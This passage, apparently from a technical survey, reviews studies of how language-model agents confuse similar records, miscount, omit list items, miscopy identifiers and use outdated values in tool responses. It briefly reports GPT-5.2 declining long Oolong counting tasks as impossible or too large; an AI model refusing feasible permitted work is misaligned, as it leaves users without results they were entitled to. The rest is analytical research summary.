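In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues used retail tasks from tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. In each of 87 tasks, they added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the real one. The benchmark's lookup tool returns only the first match. When that match was the added customer, 13 earlier models changed the wrong customer's account in about a quarter of conversations and revealed some of that customer's data in more than 90%. Two of the newest models, tested on 40 of the tasks, changed the wrong account in about a fifth of conversations.

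These agents received one record with the right name and zip code and no sign of another, so they did not misread anything. Averaged over the two possible orderings of the customers, changes to the wrong account fell from 12–13% of conversations to 4–5% when the tool returned both accounts. Changes that the agent made without first questioning the account fell from 9% to about 1%. So these agents, though older models, rarely unknowingly confused the two customers when they could see both. But they still told the user something from the other customer's records in 30% to 39% of conversations, often after reading both profiles to tell the accounts apart.

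That agrees with research on matching records. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) tests whether models can identify when two records describe the same person or organisation. A model with only 14 billion parameters scored 98% on a measure that counts both missed and false matches. This task is easier than detecting, in the middle of a long task, that there are two records to compare.

### Larger models and reasoning models

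There is good evidence that binding improves in newer models. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) used a sentence that requires a model to track two links at once: "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food." A second sentence reverses the roles for drinks, and the model must then say what Bob prepares. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the large open-weight Qwen3-235B struggled with such questions, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered them successfully.

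Bogdan and Lindsey also looked inside a smaller Qwen model to see why this is hard. At the words that describe one character, the model also stores the previous character's traits in a different form. It uses this second copy to answer questions about order, such as who came after Alice, but not questions about traits, such as who is tall. A model can therefore store a neighbouring record's data at a record without that data ending up in the answer. Newer models may have a better way of handling two links at once, but nobody has looked inside them to check. JSON also rarely requires handling two links at once, since it states each value separately.

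Other tests show the same trend. In *ExBind* (2026), which uses pictures of tables, Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose the right cell in 63 of 120 cases, and its errors were all in the right row but the wrong column. The newer and only slightly larger Qwen3-VL-4B got all 120 right. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) found that larger models are better at tracking people and things in stories, though accuracy still falls as the situation becomes more complicated. In *Merlin* (2026), GPT-5.1 and a Gemini model found the right value among many similar ones in all 50 trials at about 8,000 tokens. With only 50 trials, the true error rate could still be up to about 6%, which would be high for an agent that handles thousands of orders.

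Reasoning helps too. When Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second reservation rose from under 10% to over 90%. At high effort, it cancelled a reservation in under 5% of runs where two reservations matched and in nearly all runs where only one did. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026), a study of 16 models, found that step-by-step reasoning makes a model draw more on the table in its prompt.

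Model size alone is less reassuring. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the positional mechanism was stronger in larger Qwen models, but even models with 70 billion parameters or more relied on the other clues for items in the middle of the list. None of these tests had a leading model of late 2026 retrieve a field from one of hundreds of near-identical JSON records, so the error rate on that task is unknown. Errors are probably rare when the response is short and the records are easy to tell apart.

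The errors that remain in newer models occur when the response lacks the fact needed to tell two entities apart. The newest models Zhao and colleagues tested never acted when they could see that two reservations matched, but acted almost every time when the tool returned only one and didn't indicate that another existed. Better reading can't prevent this error, because nothing in the response shows that there is a second reservation.

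## Miscounting, incomplete lists and wrong totals

To count the open orders among the 50 in the example, a model must go through every record once, decide whether the order is open, keep a running total and stop at the end of the list. Without tools, it either writes the number immediately or works through the list in writing first.

### How small errors add up

If a response holds 200 orders and the model judges each one correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of judging all 200 correctly. Even at 99.9% accuracy per order, the chance is only about 82%.

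The total is right more often than the list, because an omission and a false inclusion can cancel out. If 100 of the 200 orders are open, the model will on average miss one open order and include one closed order, and its count will be right about 31% of the time. In more than half of those cases, the list is still wrong. That may not matter to a manager who only wants the number, but an agent told to cancel every open order will miss at least one and try to cancel at least one closed order. Comparing its count with the true total won't reveal the error.

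Errors cancel less often when few records qualify. With 10 open orders among the 200, the model misses 0.1 and wrongly includes 1.9 on average, so its count tends to be too high. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a more extreme case from content moderation. If one item in a thousand breaks the rules and the model wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, about half of the items it flags are false alarms.

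In practice, errors are rarely independent. A model that takes "awaiting payment" to mean "open" will misclassify every order with that status, and all of those errors shift the count in the same direction.

### Answering at once and counting step by step

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, compared the two ways of counting. They scattered 1 to 20 short records, each giving a city's audit score, through a text of essays and asked models to count them. Judging what to count is easy in this test because nothing else in the essays looks like an audit record. The 12 comparisons covered open-weight models from five families, with and without reasoning, on texts of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

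Models that answered without reasoning first could count only a few records. In the shortest texts, their median accuracy was 100% with three records, 30% with ten and 0% with 20. Reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over all lengths and counts, but long texts still caused errors. With five records, the reasoning version of Ministral 3 8B was right 97% of the time in the shortest texts and 70% in the longest. The version without reasoning scored 73% and 17% in the same texts.

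Shan and colleagues then looked inside two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. When the model answers immediately, some of its attention heads, which run in parallel, spread their weight over most of the records just before it writes the number. The model therefore has to get the total from a blend of the records. Its internal state at each record only roughly indicates how many came before. From these states, the researchers could identify a record's place in the sequence 46% of the time for Qwen and 40% for Gemma. Larger totals were also harder to tell apart. The noise, relative to the gap between neighbouring totals, was about eight times greater near nine records than near two.

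When the model reasons, it writes out the records one by one, and certain attention heads attend mostly to the next record. In one example, about 90% of the attention that a head gave to the records went to the next one. For Qwen, the internal state after each written item predicted the item's position 98% of the time, though the items in that test were numbered, which may have helped.

Two more experiments show how counting in writing can fail. In the first, the researchers replaced the model's internal state at one written item with its state at the next, for example replacing the state at the fifth item with the state at the sixth. The model then usually skipped the sixth record and wrote the seventh. Qwen skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, compared with none and two when the researchers left the state unchanged. The models therefore use an internal marker to keep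 their place, and they can miss a record if the marker is wrong.

In the second experiment, the researchers let the model finish its list and then erased its internal data about either the original records or the written list. Accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma without the data about the records, but fell to 1% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma without the data about the list. The models took the final number from their own list, so the total will omit any record that the list omits.

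Shan and colleagues approximate the accuracy of counting with reasoning as

accuracy ≈ (1 − γ_L)^N

where N is the number of records and γ_L is the chance of an error at each step in a text of length L. This is the same calculation as for the 200 orders, except that the errors come from finding records, not judging them. With an added term for errors that don't depend on the count, the formula predicted accuracy well even for counts left out of the fit. A good fit doesn't prove that the steps fail independently, as Shan and colleagues point out. Taken at face value, Ministral's 70% on five records means an error rate of about 7% per step, and at that rate it would count 31 open orders correctly only about 11% of the time. The leading models are much larger and probably make fewer errors per step.

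### Why transformers find counting hard

Language models use a design called the transformer, in which attention takes weighted averages. An average doesn't preserve the number of items that went into it, since ten identical items have the same average as twenty. The model has to compute the count in some other way.

*Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with counting distinct things. A customer's second order changes the average but should not change the number of customers. On 174 questions that depended on results of this kind, a Qwen model and a Gemma model scored 63 and 56 points lower when they read the records themselves than when software supplied the results. Step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen's score by about two points and lowered Gemma's by about seven.

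Model size also limits counting. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is called the embedding dimension. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) shows that a transformer can count tokens perfectly if this dimension is at least as large as the number of different tokens in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary is larger, the representations of different tokens overlap and interfere, and in practice training can't find an exact counting method. Real models have vocabularies far larger than their embedding dimension.

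Researchers have also blamed tokenisation, the splitting of text into tokens, for counting errors. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items to seven open-weight models. Every model counted random strings more accurately than common words, by 7 to 24 points, even though the strings took about four times as many tokens per item. But random strings are also easier to tell apart, so tokenisation may still play some part.

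The same study found that the models made different errors on identical lists. On one set of lists, Qwen 2.5 32B was always right when there were ten items but only 5% of the time when there were 11, which it tended to count as 12. When Llama 3.1 70B was wrong, it almost always undercounted. Even when a model answered wrongly, a simple formula applied to its internal state recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of cases. For lists this short, the models seem to have kept track of the count but failed to output it.

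Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, measured how far models can count identical items, such as a long row of "a"s separated by commas. For each of 205 models, they recorded the length up to which it gave the exact count more often than not. The median limit was 50 items, while Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and the best model reached 627. Accuracy was close to 100% up to the limit and then collapsed. Above the limit, many wrong answers were round numbers, and some were off by exactly 100. Between the earliest and latest groups of models, the median limit grew 1.6-fold, while the median context window grew about 80-fold.

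Dai and Fan also compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in the limit was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many output tokens. Shan and colleagues found large gains, and the results differ because of the items being counted. A model counting a row of identical letters can write "12 so far", but nothing marks which letter was the twelfth. City records have names and orders have order numbers, so the model can include these in its notes and use them to find its place again.

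A model that can count at most 50 identical letters may therefore still be able to count more than 50 orders. But in another of Dai and Fan's tests, six open-weight models counted one kind of item among others without reasoning, a task closer to counting the open orders in a mixed list. They were right only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts well below their limits for identical items.

### Oolong

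*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test of totals over long inputs, which has two parts. The synthetic part uses ten existing collections of short texts, such as phone messages labelled as spam or not spam, or news headlines labelled by topic. Each text gets a date and a user ID, but the model doesn't see the label. The inputs range from 1,000 to 4 million tokens, and a 128,000-token input holds about 2,000 phone messages. The researchers removed the few texts that two weaker models both labelled wrongly, so that each remaining text would be easy to label on its own.

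There are three types of questions. Counting questions ask, for example, how many messages are spam or which label is most common. User questions ask the same kinds of things about particular users, and timeline questions about dates or periods. There are 400 test questions at each length. A numerical answer scores 0.75 raised to the power of its error, so an answer of 29 earns 0.56 points if the correct count is 31. Because wrong answers can earn partial credit, a score of 60 doesn't mean that 60% of the answers were right.

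The other part uses transcripts of Critical Role, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons for hours at a time. Fans have counted the dice rolls and spells in each episode by hand, and the questions ask for these totals. Each input contains one to 24 episodes, or 55,000 to 1.3 million tokens. The judging is harder here. For example, in one scene the players mention many numbers but make only seven rolls, and in another a player takes back a roll and repeats it, so the two count as one.

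The table shows scores out of 100 for six models.

| Model | Synthetic, 8K tokens | Synthetic, 32K | Synthetic, 128K | Real, 55K | Real, 175K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |
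| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 47.9 | 20.8 |

Bertsch and colleagues tested which step caused the errors by adding the correct label to every text in the synthetic part. The model then only had to find the relevant texts and add them up. The scores of four models rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain wasn't consistently larger for longer inputs. Most of the errors therefore came from finding and adding up the texts rather than from labeling them.

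*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the most recent Oolong score for a frontier model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64% on 50 synthetic questions of 128,000 tokens when it read the text directly, and 70% to 86% when it worked through one of four harnesses. The direct score is well above GPT-5's 46, but with only 50 questions its margin of error is about 13 points.

*Trained Agentic Context Management*, published in October 2026, reports that GPT-5.4's score fell from 72 at 10,000 tokens to 48 at 320,000. Random guessing would have scored 23 and 16 at those lengths. Each length had 30 questions, so the individual scores are imprecise, but the decline is clear. No scores seem to be available for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 or their successors.

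### When the reasoning runs out

Some of the low Oolong scores occurred because the model reached its output limit while still reasoning and never gave an answer, not because it miscounted. Developers limit how much a model may write, and labeling 2,000 messages in writing takes 40,000 tokens even at only 20 tokens each.

At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro hit its output limit on 64% of the synthetic questions, although the input filled only a quarter of its context window. Gemini 3 Pro did so on 45%. DeepSeek-R1 gave no answer in 56% of a sample of its attempts, and about three-quarters of those unanswered attempts ended mid-sentence. It usually tried to label every text before deciding which ones mattered. On the Critical Role questions, where much of the transcript is irrelevant, it had less of this trouble and outscored two of OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini.

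GPT-5.2 often declined to answer, describing the task as impossible or too large. At 256,000 tokens, it attempted 32% of the synthetic questions and got 53% of those right. GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% of those right, so it gave about twice as many correct answers overall. For an agent, a refusal may still be less harmful than a wrong total, because the user learns that the number is missing.

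More reasoning effort doesn't always help. GPT-5-nano did better with high effort than with low effort on short inputs, but the difference nearly disappeared beyond 64,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that on short inputs the extra effort may lead the model to go through the texts one by one, which it has no room to do on long inputs. For Gemini 3 Pro, longer reasoning was associated with more wrong answers among questions of the same length. The extra reasoning may not have caused the errors, since harder questions could lead to both.

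### Lists that leave things out

Errors can't cancel out when the task is to list every record that meets a condition. Pham and colleagues built two tasks in which only an exact and complete list counts as correct. In one, the model has to search about 120,000 tokens of documents for the five people out of 160 who satisfy several conditions. Reading the documents directly, GPT-5.6 Sol got 58% of these lists right, Gemini 3.8 Flash got 12%, and the open-weight GLM-5.3 got none. In the other, the model has to find the 15 memos out of 700 that contradict facts stated elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol got 44% of these lists right, and the other four models got none.

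A model can score 44% while missing only a few of the memos. If it finds each memo with a probability of 95% and adds no wrong ones, it will get all 15 right only 46% of the time. These tasks also require more than checking a field in each record, because the evidence is spread over several documents. An agent that filters orders by status should do better.

*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) gives two reasons why models leave items out when they write a list in one pass. Without a fixed sequence, the model has no way to tell whether the list is complete. It may also stop early because the list is getting long, even if it has recognised further items. A JSON array partly solves the first problem because it has a sequence and an end. But the model still has to follow that sequence, and even a list of every item in the array can't include the 93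 orders the agent never fetched.

Telling the model how many items to find doesn't make its list more reliable. *Padding to k* (2026) tested eight open-weight models on extracting items such as the people named in a text. The models left out 17% of the true items when the prompt gave no number and 22% when it asked for exactly three or five items. In texts with fewer true items than the number requested, the share of lists with too many entries rose from 35% to 51%.

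A number suggested in the prompt can also change what the model finds. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) describes a passage with four language errors, of which GPT-4o found one. When the prompt suggested six, GPT-4o listed six, but five were trivial or not errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 cut its list for another passage from 11 errors to two when the prompt suggested two. These are individual examples, and identifying language errors leaves more room for interpretation than reading a status field. Still, an agent's context often contains such numbers, for example an employee's remark that "about 30" orders should be open. If the agent then reports 30, the match is weak evidence that it counted correctly.

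### The cheapest, the latest and the average

The same error can damage one kind of result more than another. If the model overlooks one open order at random, it will probably still find the cheapest, because that is unlikely to be the order it missed. Wrongly including an order can do more harm. If the model treats a cancelled order for a 3.00 cable as open, that order becomes the cheapest.

An error on a single record can equally change the latest date, and the risk also depends on how the tool sorts the list. If the oldest orders come first and the model stops early, it misses the newest ones. In Oolong, the gap between GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5-nano was more than four times as large on questions asking for a date as on questions asking for a label. One reason may be that a few errors usually don't change the most common label unless two labels are nearly tied.

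Leaving out one typical order barely changes an average, but misreading one price can change it a lot. If the model reads 64.00 as 640.00 in a list of 31 open orders, the average rises by more than 18. A sum is wrong by the full amount of every missing order. An average depends on both the sum and the count, so an error in either can make it wrong. A wrong average is also harder to spot than a wrong minimum, because no single record contains the correct value.

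## Copying identifiers and numbers

An order number, unlike an average, already appears in the tool response, so the model only has to copy its eight digits. Current models usually do this correctly. They mostly fail where two pieces of text look alike, because of the way models copy.

### How a model copies text

A model copies an order number token by token, and before each token it has to find its place in the context again. Attention heads called induction heads do much of this. At each token of the context, a head in an earlier layer stores information about the token just before it. An induction head uses this information to find where the preceding tokens match the ones the model has just written, and makes the token that came next there more likely. If the model has just written "desk", the head finds "desk lamp" in the response and makes "lamp" more likely.

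This works well when every short run of tokens occurs only once. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof that, under this condition, even a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings this way.

The order numbers in the example don't meet the condition. Suppose the software splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, so that the Leeds order becomes 482, 139, 07 and the Cardiff order becomes 482, 139, 70. Once the model has written 482 and 139, both records match equally well. Looking a little further back doesn't help, because the same field name comes before both numbers. To write 07 rather than 70, the model has to use the link between this number and Leeds.

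If the model goes wrong at this point, it writes 48213970, which is a complete, real order number. The same can happen if each digit is its own token. After a wrong 7 in seventh place, only the Cardiff number still matches, so the model is likely to finish with 0. An apparent swap of two digits may therefore be a switch from copying one record to copying another. This follows from the mechanism, but nobody appears to have traced it in a real tool response.

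Identifiers often begin with the same characters. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) lists identifier schemes from public documentation. Ticket and issue numbers often count up, and other identifiers contain the time of creation. Even a UUID, a 36-character identifier meant to be unique everywhere, can start with a timestamp. The three sample UUIDs in Dexter's *Why We Replace UUIDs With Short IDs Before Sending Data to LLMs* (2026), a post by a company whose software categorises spending, all begin with 019befe8.

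A model can also mix up parts of a single identifier. In *Gpt-4.1-mini breaks the GUUIDs*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes a UUID whose last two groups were abf5 and 333181908ab1. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the last group as 333181908abf5, following "ab" with "f5" as in the previous group. This is only one case, but it is the kind of error matching would produce.

### Long and repetitive strings

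*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus on two copying tasks. In the first, the models had to reproduce a string 128 to 4,095 characters long that used only two different symbols, such as 0 and 1. In the second, they had to turn 200 to 500 comma-separated measurements from simulated experiments into a Python list. The measurements repeated in a cycle of two to ten values. Only a perfect copy counted as correct.

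All five models failed on a substantial share of the strings, although even the longest fitted easily into their context windows. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50%. DeepSeek and Qwen ran with reasoning turned off and Gemini with it set to low, so these models might do better with more reasoning.

To test the effect of repetition, Wen and colleagues built strings of 1,000 letters by repeating a block of four to ten letters, then changed some letters at random. GPT-5.5, Gemini and Qwen all copied the strings less accurately when more of the blocks were intact.

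Wen and colleagues explain this by comparing two ways a model can copy. It can match the last few tokens, as induction heads do, or it can use position, fetching the 500th token when it has to write the 500th. Copying by position would work for any string, but it is hard to learn because the distance between a token and its copy depends on the string's length. They prove that a one-layer transformer with the usual kinds of position encoding (which makes token positions available to attention) can't copy every string of up to five symbols drawn from a two-symbol alphabet. Two layers are enough in principle, so the obstacle seems to lie in what models learn during training. A small model they trained to copy used both matching and position. When it failed, some of its attention went to wrong tokens near the right one.

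To fix this, the researchers treat text as a grid. Each token gets a row number, which goes up at every line break, and a column number, which counts from the start of the line. If the original is on one line and the copy on the next, a token and its copy stay a fixed number of columns apart, however long the line is. The researchers trained models from scratch with each position encoding, then trained them further to copy strings of up to about 1,000 tokens made from two symbols. The table shows the share of strings that the models with 1.4 billion parameters copied perfectly. In the "uneven" strings, one symbol is usually more common than the other. The "recursive" strings, which the models had not seen in training, contain many repeats of their own earlier parts.

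| Position encoding | Strings | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Uneven | 99.6% | 26.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Grid | Uneven | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 61.8% |
| Standard | Recursive | 21.6% | 8.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Grid | Recursive | 100% | 98.1% | 92.6% | 87.3% |

The two models scored about the same on common-sense questions, so the grid doesn't seem to harm other abilities. But it may not help much with tool calls, because an order number in the middle of a JSON record doesn't share a fixed column with the argument of a later call, and JSON often has no line breaks. Wen and colleagues also built a version that learns its own rows and columns, but they tested it only on copying whole strings.

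### Why random text is easier

*Copying Under Repetition*, published in October 2026, found that leading models copy random text almost perfectly but sometimes fail badly on repetitive text. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 on strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. Some strings were random, some were made of blocks that each repeated one letter about 100 times on average, and some were a single letter throughout. When asked to copy 300 "b"s, Qwen3.5 once wrote 79,984 characters. It also returned 112 empty answers on the repetitive strings and none on the random ones.

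To copy a string of identical letters, a model has to keep count. For example, OpenAI's software splits 300 "b"s into 75 identical tokens, and the model has to stop after exactly 75. It can't tell from the last few tokens how many it has already written.

Guo and colleagues also show that a transformer can learn to avoid the problem. The first layer of their small two-layer model can record each token's distance from a start marker as its remainders when divided by 5, 7, 11 and 13. The combination of remainders repeats only every 5,005 tokens, so it identifies each position in a shorter string regardless of the string's content. After training on strings of up to 2,000 letters, the model was nearly perfect up to 5,000. Its accuracy on random strings fell to almost zero just past 5,005, which suggests that it was using the remainders. Larger models with five standard position encodings averaged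 at most 26% accuracy on strings of one repeated letter near the 2,000-letter training limit.

The two studies got different results on whether leading models can copy because they used different strings. With two symbols there are 256 possible runs of eight, so in a string of 1,000 symbols each run occurs about four times on average. Matching the last eight symbols therefore leaves several possible positions. With 26 letters there are about 309 million possible runs of six, and a random string of 3,000 letters has about a 1.5% chance of containing the same six-letter run twice. Tokens often hold several letters, which changes these figures but not the contrast. In both studies, models made errors where matching was ambiguous.

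Neither study tested identifiers inside real tool responses. The models had to copy everything they received rather than select one value from a list, and most of the strings were far longer than an order number. The results suggest that a model can reliably copy one short identifier with nothing similar around it, but they don't show how often it confuses two order numbers in a list of 50.

Length alone doesn't seem to make a number very hard to copy. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open-weight models to copy lists of decimals, each with about 28 digits, into Python code. With 100 numbers in the list, gpt-oss-120b made no mistakes in about 200 runs, or some 20,000 numbers in all. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 runs produced a perfect copy.

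Most of the longer copies probably failed because the model left numbers out rather than getting digits wrong. The best run with 500 numbers contained 271 of them, possibly because the model hit an output limit or stopped early. More than half of the 500-number runs contained none of the expected numbers. An agent that has to pass hundreds of order numbers to one tool could therefore leave many out. The test also counted rounded numbers as missing, so it doesn't separate omissions from shortened decimals, which can matter when an agent passes settings to a simulator.

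In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi-K2.6 transcribed pages of tool output from images. Many of their errors were in long runs of digits, where the models repeated part of the number, miscounted zeros or transposed digits. Some of these errors may come from misreading the image, so they are weak evidence about copying from text.

### Three kinds of wrong identifier

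An agent that writes the wrong string in a tool call has made one of three errors:

- A garbled identifier appears nowhere in the response. The agent writes 48213097 instead of 48213907.
- Another record's identifier is real but belongs to something else. The agent writes 48213970, the Cardiff order.
- An identifier of the wrong kind belongs in a different field. The agent puts the customer's ID where the tool expects an order number.

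The simplest protection is for the tool to check that the record exists, which most databases do anyway when they look it up. This catches a garbled identifier unless it happens to match another record, but it never catches an identifier copied from the wrong record. For example, order 48213970 exists, is open, contains a desk lamp and belongs to an M. Lopez, so the tool could check all four facts and still cancel the wrong order.

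An existence check may also miss an identifier of the wrong kind. If the shop numbers customers and orders separately, each starting from 1, customer 3051 and order 3051 can both exist. Identifiers that include their type avoid this. Tarkhanov (2025) describes one such format, in which an invoice has the identifier gid://moneymaker/Invoice/32. A tool for invoices can then reject a customer identifier. But the number at the end is a serial number, and Tarkhanov points out that a model can construct such identifiers itself. If the model writes 33 instead of 32, the type is still right and the invoice probably exists.

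### Random and consecutive numbering

Whether a garbled identifier does harm depends largely on what share of the possible identifiers is in use. The table shows, for a shop with 100,000 orders, the chance that one wrong character at a random position turns one order's identifier into another's.

| Numbering | Chance of hitting another order |
|---|---|
| Consecutive, from 48200000 to 48299999 | 62.5% |
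| Random eight-digit numbers | 0.1% |
| Random codes of six letters and digits | 0.005% |
| Random UUIDs | about 2 in 10³² |

When order numbers are consecutive, any change to the last five of the eight digits gives another existing order. Swapping two neighbouring digits is nearly as dangerous, since four of the seven possible swaps in 48213907 give another order. The shop's system might still not allow some of these orders to be cancelled, for example because they have already shipped.

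The copying mechanism draws the model towards other text in its context, so real errors are not random. With consecutive numbers this makes things worse, because joining the start of one number to the end of another often produces a real identifier. With random UUIDs, the same mistake almost certainly produces an identifier that doesn't exist, although copying the whole of the wrong UUID still produces a valid one.

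A rejected call is usually better than a wrong cancellation, because the agent can look up the number again. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks, found no significant correlation between how often models caused tool errors and how many tasks they completed, and suggests that error messages may help models adjust.

Recovery takes extra work, though, and agents don't always manage it. *StateMirror* (2026) studied coding agents whose tool calls rested on false assumptions, such as a file that didn't exist. When the agents recovered, they took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens to make a well-founded new attempt. In 30.3% of cases they never tried again. These agents had guessed rather than miscopied, so the figures are only a rough guide to recovery from copying errors. A lookup tool may also respond to a garbled order number with an empty list instead of an error,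 and the agent could then tell the customer that the order doesn't exist.

### How often agents get identifiers wrong

No published test appears to measure how often leading models of late 2026 miscopy an identifier from a long tool response. The nearest evidence suggests that such errors are uncommon. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested ten combinations of models and harnesses, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks such as issuing a refund. The agent had to use the right tool on the right target with exactly the right arguments. Agents often acted before they had the necessary evidence or stopped investigating too early, but once they had the evidence for a single action, they usually carried it out correctly.

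Tasks with a chain of actions, such as issuing a refund and then putting the refund number in a message to the customer, were harder. The ten combinations completed between 12% and 65% of these tasks. Missing evidence and unfinished work also count as failures, so the score doesn't show how often agents made copying errors.

Small models seem to have more trouble with the arguments of a tool call than with choosing the tool. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From State to Action*, trained Qwen3 models to track the state of a task before each call. With their best method, models with 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters both chose the right tool about 99% of the time. When the arguments also had to be exactly right, the smaller model scored 85% and the larger 95%. The arguments include dates and names as well as identifiers, so copying errors may make up only a small part of the gap.

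### Shorter and more readable identifiers

Anthropic's 2025 guide *Writing effective tools for agents* advises developers not to return technical identifiers such as UUIDs where a name would do. Anthropic found that replacing UUIDs with readable text, or even with numbers counting up from 0, significantly improved Claude's precision in retrieval tasks, though the guide gives no figures.

Hale's *Using UUIDs in prompts is bad* reports a small test at a company that makes tools for AI developers. Claude Haiku had to group 200 items by class, using 100 different class identifiers. It made 29 errors in one run and 68 in another with UUIDs, compared with 7 and 5 with whole numbers. When a program replaced the UUIDs with whole numbers beforehand and converted them back afterwards, Haiku made 5 and 6 errors. Claude Opus 4 scored 80% with UUIDs and 100% with whole numbers.

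The errors include wrong counts and missing classes as well as misspelled identifiers, so the test doesn't isolate copying. The UUIDs also made the prompt longer, since Hale counted 24 tokens for each, compared with one for a number below 1,000. There were only two runs, and one had more than twice as many errors as the other, but the difference between UUIDs and whole numbers is still too large to dismiss. It disappeared in an easier version with 100 items and 50 classes, where all three methods gave two to four errors, so shorter identifiers may matter most when a response contains many of them. Dexter reports the same pattern in its own product. Models swapped characters, mixed up two UUIDs or invented one, and these errors became more frequent as the number of UUIDs in the prompt grew.

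However, several records can share the same readable name. The forum user with the garbled UUID was running a robot in a virtual world, where it might be near four trees and two chairs with identical names. Without some kind of identifier, the model couldn't have specified which chair it meant.

Short numbers make copying errors rarer but harder to detect. If a list numbers its records from 0 to 49, a tool will accept 18 in place of 17 because both are valid. Dexter instead uses random six-character codes such as a7x2k9, which its software converts back to UUIDs after the model answers. The company chose to mix letters and digits because its prompts are full of prices and quantities, and the model was more likely to confuse a plain number with one of those. Random codes also make errors easier to detect, because almost every possible string is unused. With 20 codes in a prompt, a random wrong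 code has about a one in 100 million chance of matching another record, and Dexter's software returns nothing for a code it didn't issue.

Codes like these are a simple form of handle, a short label that stands in for a stored value. They would also remove the shared beginning of the two Lopez order numbers, so the model would no longer have to choose between two matching places halfway through copying one. But a model that had already chosen the Cardiff customer would still copy the Cardiff code, probably accurately.

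## Using values that are out of date

In the order-list example, the agent may report the old price of 64.00 because it overlooks the newer price in its context, or because the shop changed the price after the agent last checked. Reading the context more carefully helps only in the first case.

### Recalling the latest of several values

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested whether models can report the last value in a series of updates, such as a patient's latest blood-pressure reading. The test used 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform". Each category received between 3 and 400 values in turn, with updates for different categories mixed at random. The model then had to give the last value for every category, which requires no calculation.

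Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of points. After a few updates, wrong answers were usually values from just before the last update. With more updates, they came from further back, and with the most updates, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared. Telling the models to forget or ignore the earlier updates barely helped.

More updates also make the prompt longer. To separate the two effects, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same length and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two categories, but its accuracy was below 5% with 46. Length therefore can't be the only cause, but asking for more categories also gives the model more to report, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of interference.

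In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B short lists in which one variable received several values in turn, among unrelated lines. With eight old values in the list, the model gave the current value 51% of the time in a 20-line list and 38% of the time in an 80-line list. As a control, they used lists of the same length with no old values, and the model was nearly always right. The old values therefore caused the errors, and longer lists made them more common.

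The wrong answers also suggest that the old values caused the failures. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. The other two were values of something else in the list, so none were invented. Larger models could handle more updates. With 64 old values, GPT-4o failed on 7 of 50 lists, each time giving one of the two most recent old values.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) compared how well 39 models recalled the first and latest values from the same sequences. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% on both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Over the whole range, every model was better at recalling the first value. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable memory tests, where new information disrupts old information more than the reverse.

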